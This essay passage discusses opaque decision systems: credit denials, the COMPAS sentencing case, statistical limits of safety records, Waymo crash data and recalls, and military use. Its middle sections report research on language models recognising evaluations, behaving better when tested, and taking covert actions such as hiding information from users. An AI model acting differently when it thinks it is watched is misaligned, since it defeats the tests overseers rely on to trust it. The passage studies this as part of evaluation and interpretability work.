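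US lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit, even when a complex model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said so in 2022, and added in 2023 that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on this guidance staying in force. A lender therefore takes a legal risk if it uses a model and can't find out why that model refuses people.

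### A secret score in a criminal court

A defendant has much more to lose than a loan applicant, but may learn less about a score that a court uses against him. In 2013 Eric Loomis faced charges in Wisconsin over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. The judge had mentioned Loomis's COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret and he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy.

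In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal, reasoning that he could check the information behind his scores because it came from public records and his own answers. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court let judges keep using the scores within limits, but the written warnings had to mention that the company kept the method secret, that the scores were based on data about groups, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool rated minority offenders.

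Checking the inputs is useful because typing errors are common in COMPAS forms, but it doesn't let a defendant contest, for example, the weight the formula gives to his age. A warning that the method is secret doesn't help him do so either. The assurance about the sentence is also hard to verify, since people are often wrong about what influenced their decisions. By Vredenburgh's test, a prison sentence is clearly a high-stakes harm, so the defendant should get at least as good an explanation as a refused borrower gets.

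The court could have required more disclosure without making the formula public. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that companies and public bodies may use trade secrets, or the fear that people will game a system, as an excuse to hide poor decisions. They point out that disclosure can be partial, because the public, the people affected and commercial competitors need different information. They would first require error rates for different groups, which reveal little about how a system works, and demand more information if the rates look suspicious. In Loomis's case, the company could also have shown the formula in confidence to an independent expert, who could then have told the court how much Loomis's age had added to his score.

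## Opacity in systems whose failures could cost lives

Nobody can undo a fatal crash, whereas a refused borrower can apply to another bank and a prisoner can appeal. The usual argument for using an unexplained system that could kill people is that it has run for a long time without killing anyone. The value of that record depends on its length and on whether the system will keep working as it has.

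### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital's model has recommended 1,000 doses of a drug without one dangerous mistake. The doctors want to know how high the model's true failure rate could still be. If each dose has the same chance p of being dangerous, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of n safe doses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate the doctors can't rule out is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

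(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 doses this is 0.3%, or one dangerous dose in 333. The model may be much safer than that, but the record doesn't show it.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

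Even a very safe fleet could easily fail this test.

| Fleet's true death rate | Deaths expected in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 0.3 | 74% |

After one death, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the fleet's death rate were the same as for human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 400 years.

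"Driving to Safety" concludes that test drives alone can't show that driverless cars are safe enough before they are released. Injuries are a more practical measure than deaths because they are about 70 times as common, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths.

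### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

Robbins thought a city might have to ban pedestrians and human drivers before it could accept opaque driverless cars. Waymo has put its driverless cars into ordinary traffic in a few cities. The cars use neural networks to recognise what is around them and predict how it will move, so nobody can fully explain their driving, but there is now a lot of evidence about how often they crash.

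The main peer-reviewed comparison is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The benchmark is the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, with three adjustments:

- It leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven little.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
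- It allows for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

The cars had fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

The comparison couldn't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even if the cars had caused no deaths, that would only have shown that their rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, almost five times the human rate.

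Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo's own researchers produce these comparisons, but the crash data come from reports that the law requires, and anyone can download them.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar reduction in injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that researchers looked at about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After they excluded incidents that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported to the police, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix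 to 4% more in Austin, where there were too few miles to conclude much.

Insurance data suggest that little of the difference comes from Waymo's cars being newer than most, although new cars are safer whoever drives them. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for the whole driving population and 90% lower than for recent cars with driver-assistance features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

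Waymo's rate of fatal crashes remains uncertain. The company says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. That combined count still means that at most 3 of its crashes can have been fatal. The 95% upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none were fatal and 2.9 if all 3 were. The lower figure is about the same as the national death rate, but that rate is only a rough standard because it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles, and counts people killed instead of fatal crashes.

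With so few deaths, the result depends heavily on which ones researchers count. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark does too, so the comparison is fair, but two or three such accidents could decide whether the cars pass the test for deaths.

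The evidence on injuries is strong enough that anyone who wanted to ban the cars for being opaque would have to justify several hundred additional injury crashes. But Waymo could gather that evidence only by putting the cars on public roads, so the first passengers had to rely on other evidence. Waymo's included simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

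The evidence also doesn't extend to other companies. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage. The president of IIHS says the current system for collecting data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### When conditions change

The 3/n rule applies only if future trials are like past ones. A thousand safe doses in adults are weak evidence that a drug is safe for children, and 271 million miles on city streets are weak evidence of safety on freeways or in snow. The system can change too. Waymo combines miles driven with many versions of its software, so today's cars aren't quite the same as the ones that drove those miles. Restarting the count after each update would avoid this problem, but then no version would drive far enough to provide strong evidence of its safety.

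A recent recall shows how an unusual situation can make a system with an excellent record fail. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Closed ramps are rare, so this fault could kill the few people who encountered it and still barely change the overall crash rate.

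The other fault was that Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, when children might be crossing the road. The company recalled the software in December 2025 and said the correction had reached all its cars by 17 November. But most of the incidents reported to the US road safety regulator happened after that date. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026).

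Waymo reported no collisions with anyone in these incidents, so crash statistics couldn't have revealed the fault. People found it by watching how the cars behaved. Near misses like these are valuable evidence because they are much more common than deaths. People can spot them without understanding the software, although engineers who knew exactly why the cars drove on might have corrected the fault on their first attempt.

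### When a system can recognise a test

Past performance can also mislead if a system behaves differently during tests. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to use their full pollution controls only during official emissions tests. More tests of the same kind would have strengthened the false impression that the cars ran cleanly on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose. A language model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because its training texts describe AI tests and its training rewards good behaviour in test-like situations. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests it takes, and always behaves well in those. Only the other (1 − r)n tests tell us anything about how it behaves in ordinary use, so the limit on its failure rate becomes

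p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the model's failure rate would be 0.03% if it recognised none of them as tests and 0.3% if it recognised 90%. If it recognised all of them, the tests would set no limit. These limits also hold only if the unrecognised tests are typical of ordinary use.

Advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. The scale is the same as for the detectors of harmful requests, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

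That experiment asked the models to look for tests, but they sometimes do so unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model in September 2025, says the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described an outside assessment by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Apollo saw no new serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought its results would be weak evidence without substantial further work.

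There is evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave, although a model that recognises one may still behave the same way in ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from a user. Covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4% in published tests. However, the trained models also more often mentioned that they were being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to include recognition of the test, and more common when they altered it to leave that recognition out. The training probably helped, but the fall to 0.4% overstates its effect.

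### Internal evidence in decisions to release a model

Developers can make tests more realistic, but it is hard to show that a model has not recognised one, because it may do so without mentioning it in its output. Developers can also look for signs of recognition by analysing the model's internals. Anthropic first included this kind of evidence in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activations associated with recognising tests and artificial situations, suppressed them, and repeated some of the safety tests. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases, so the model's good results had depended partly on recognising the tests. Anthropic released the model anyway and called it its best-aligned so far, because it still compared well with earlier models.

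This check was useful because repeating the ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. But it can't show how the model would behave if it were sure nobody was testing it, because suppression can miss relevant directions and disturb other concepts. The internal evidence helped Anthropic decide how much to trust its tests, but it did not replace them.

Internal analysis also contributed to the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers used written descriptions of the model's activations to trace its replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples. Tracing a known fault is easier than certifying that a model has no others, which is the assurance a developer would most like before release.

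### How much to expect from interpretability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers need something close to such a certificate. He expected AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. He thought they would be central to the economy and national security, and would act with so much autonomy that he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people not to understand how they work.

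Amodei's essay compares interpretability to a brain scan. Developers would examine each new model for a tendency to deceive people or seek power, as a doctor looks for a tumour, and then check whether further training had removed it. Amodei set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. Amodei worried that interpretability might take five or ten years to mature and that powerful AI might arrive first, and so urged companies and academics to put more effort into the research at once.

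Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of hope a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda thinks the research is worth doing but doubts it can give high confidence that a model is safe. Current methods lose some of the information in a model's activations, and nobody knows whether the lost part matters. Finding a sign of deception is also much easier than showing there is none, because researchers can't list everything a model represents. Nanda sees similar limits to tests of behaviour, and recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

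Combining safeguards works well if they fail independently. If three checks each miss 20% of dangerous models and their failures are unrelated, only 0.8% (0.2³) of those models will pass all three. But suppose all three checks test behaviour, and 10% of dangerous models can recognise such tests and behave well during them. Then more than 10% will pass, however many similar tests the developer adds. Replacing one test with an internal check that catches half of these models would cut that 10% to 5%. A mediocre internal check can therefore help more than another good behavioural test, which makes Nanda's view that no method is reliable compatible with Amodei's view that interpretability is urgent.

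Nanda and Amodei differ less in their later statements. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues explained that their team would no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on narrower problems where it could measure success. As an example of useful work, they cited suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still gave interpretability an important role, but listed it alongside better training, monitoring, public disclosure and legislation.

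The main remaining disagreement is over how reliable the methods can become. So far the evidence favours Nanda. The methods described earlier have found real faults, but written descriptions of activations still contain false statements, and no one has shown that any method detects most problems in a model whose problems aren't already known. Even if Anthropic misses Amodei's deadline next year, his argument for doing the research would still hold, but a developer who planned to rely on finished methods would need another plan.

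### Judgement in place of explanation

Soldiers may have to use an opaque system before it has a long track record or a good explanation. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Wood and Rebera argue that soldiers can do so responsibly if they have good practical judgement, meaning the ability to see what matters in a situation without following a rule. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing and poses no threat. A person with good judgement might notice this and hold fire.

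Wood and Rebera think judgement can justify using some opaque systems, but their default is not to deploy one. They also treat judgement as a limited resource that runs down as people get tired or overloaded. In their example, a commander can handle the threats she faces now but expects to lose control if the enemy opens another front. If she has no simpler system and nobody to delegate to, she may hand part of the work to an opaque system. She might let it sort surveillance data, or let it fire without asking her, but only at incoming missiles and drones. People who lack the judgement for such choices shouldn't be allowed to make them, and their superiors are responsible for preventing it.

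Users can also get to know a system without understanding how it works inside, much as a dog handler learns to read a dog. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) develops a similar idea of people as handlers, and observes that in practice models with explanations can be as opaque to users as models without them.

The comparison with dogs shows that the argument depends on frequent, immediate feedback. A handler gives a dog dozens of commands a day and sees at once what it does. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people can trust expert intuition only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had plenty of practice with clear feedback. Nurses and firefighters often meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasters generally don't.

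Some military uses do meet these conditions. Wood and Rebera describe a system that flags possible threats on video, with a person checking each one before anyone acts on it. Someone who reviews fifty alerts a day will soon learn which kinds of object confuse the system. But the reviewer sees only the false alarms and not the armed people the system failed to flag, just as the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

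Feedback is much rarer for a system that shoots down missiles. Suppose an officer has seen one fire 20 times without a mistake. The exact version of the formula above gives an upper limit of 14% on its error rate. A system that makes a mistake in one engagement out of 20 would still have a 36% chance of producing this record. The officer can't tell from 20 engagements whether the system is safe, even if she feels she knows it well. She may not even know that all 20 were correct, since it can be hard to establish what a destroyed object was. If the developer retrains the system every few weeks, some of what she has learned may no longer apply.

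The default against deployment makes this worse. Wood and Rebera want commanders to use opaque systems only when their own judgement is about to fail, partly so that they don't lose their skills. But commanders who follow this advice will have little experience with a system when they first rely on it, exhausted and under attack. They also have to judge how tired they are, which is harder when they are tired. Exercises would give them more practice, but like any test, an exercise can mislead if a real enemy does something the planners didn't expect.

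Wood and Rebera present judgement as an addition to technical safeguards and rules. Their argument is most convincing when the judgement is about the setting, which a commander knows well even when she doesn't know the system well. For example, she can let a system fire only for the next hour and only over a stretch of sea that she has closed to civilian ships and aircraft, and those limits hold however the system works.

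Limiting a weapon to certain kinds of target is a weaker safeguard, because the weapon itself has to recognise them. In 2003, US Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen. The batteries had identified the British jet as an incoming missile, so an order to fire only at missiles would not have saved its crew. The Patriot follows rules that engineers wrote and could inspect, but the soldiers operating it had seen few real engagements and had learned in training to trust it.
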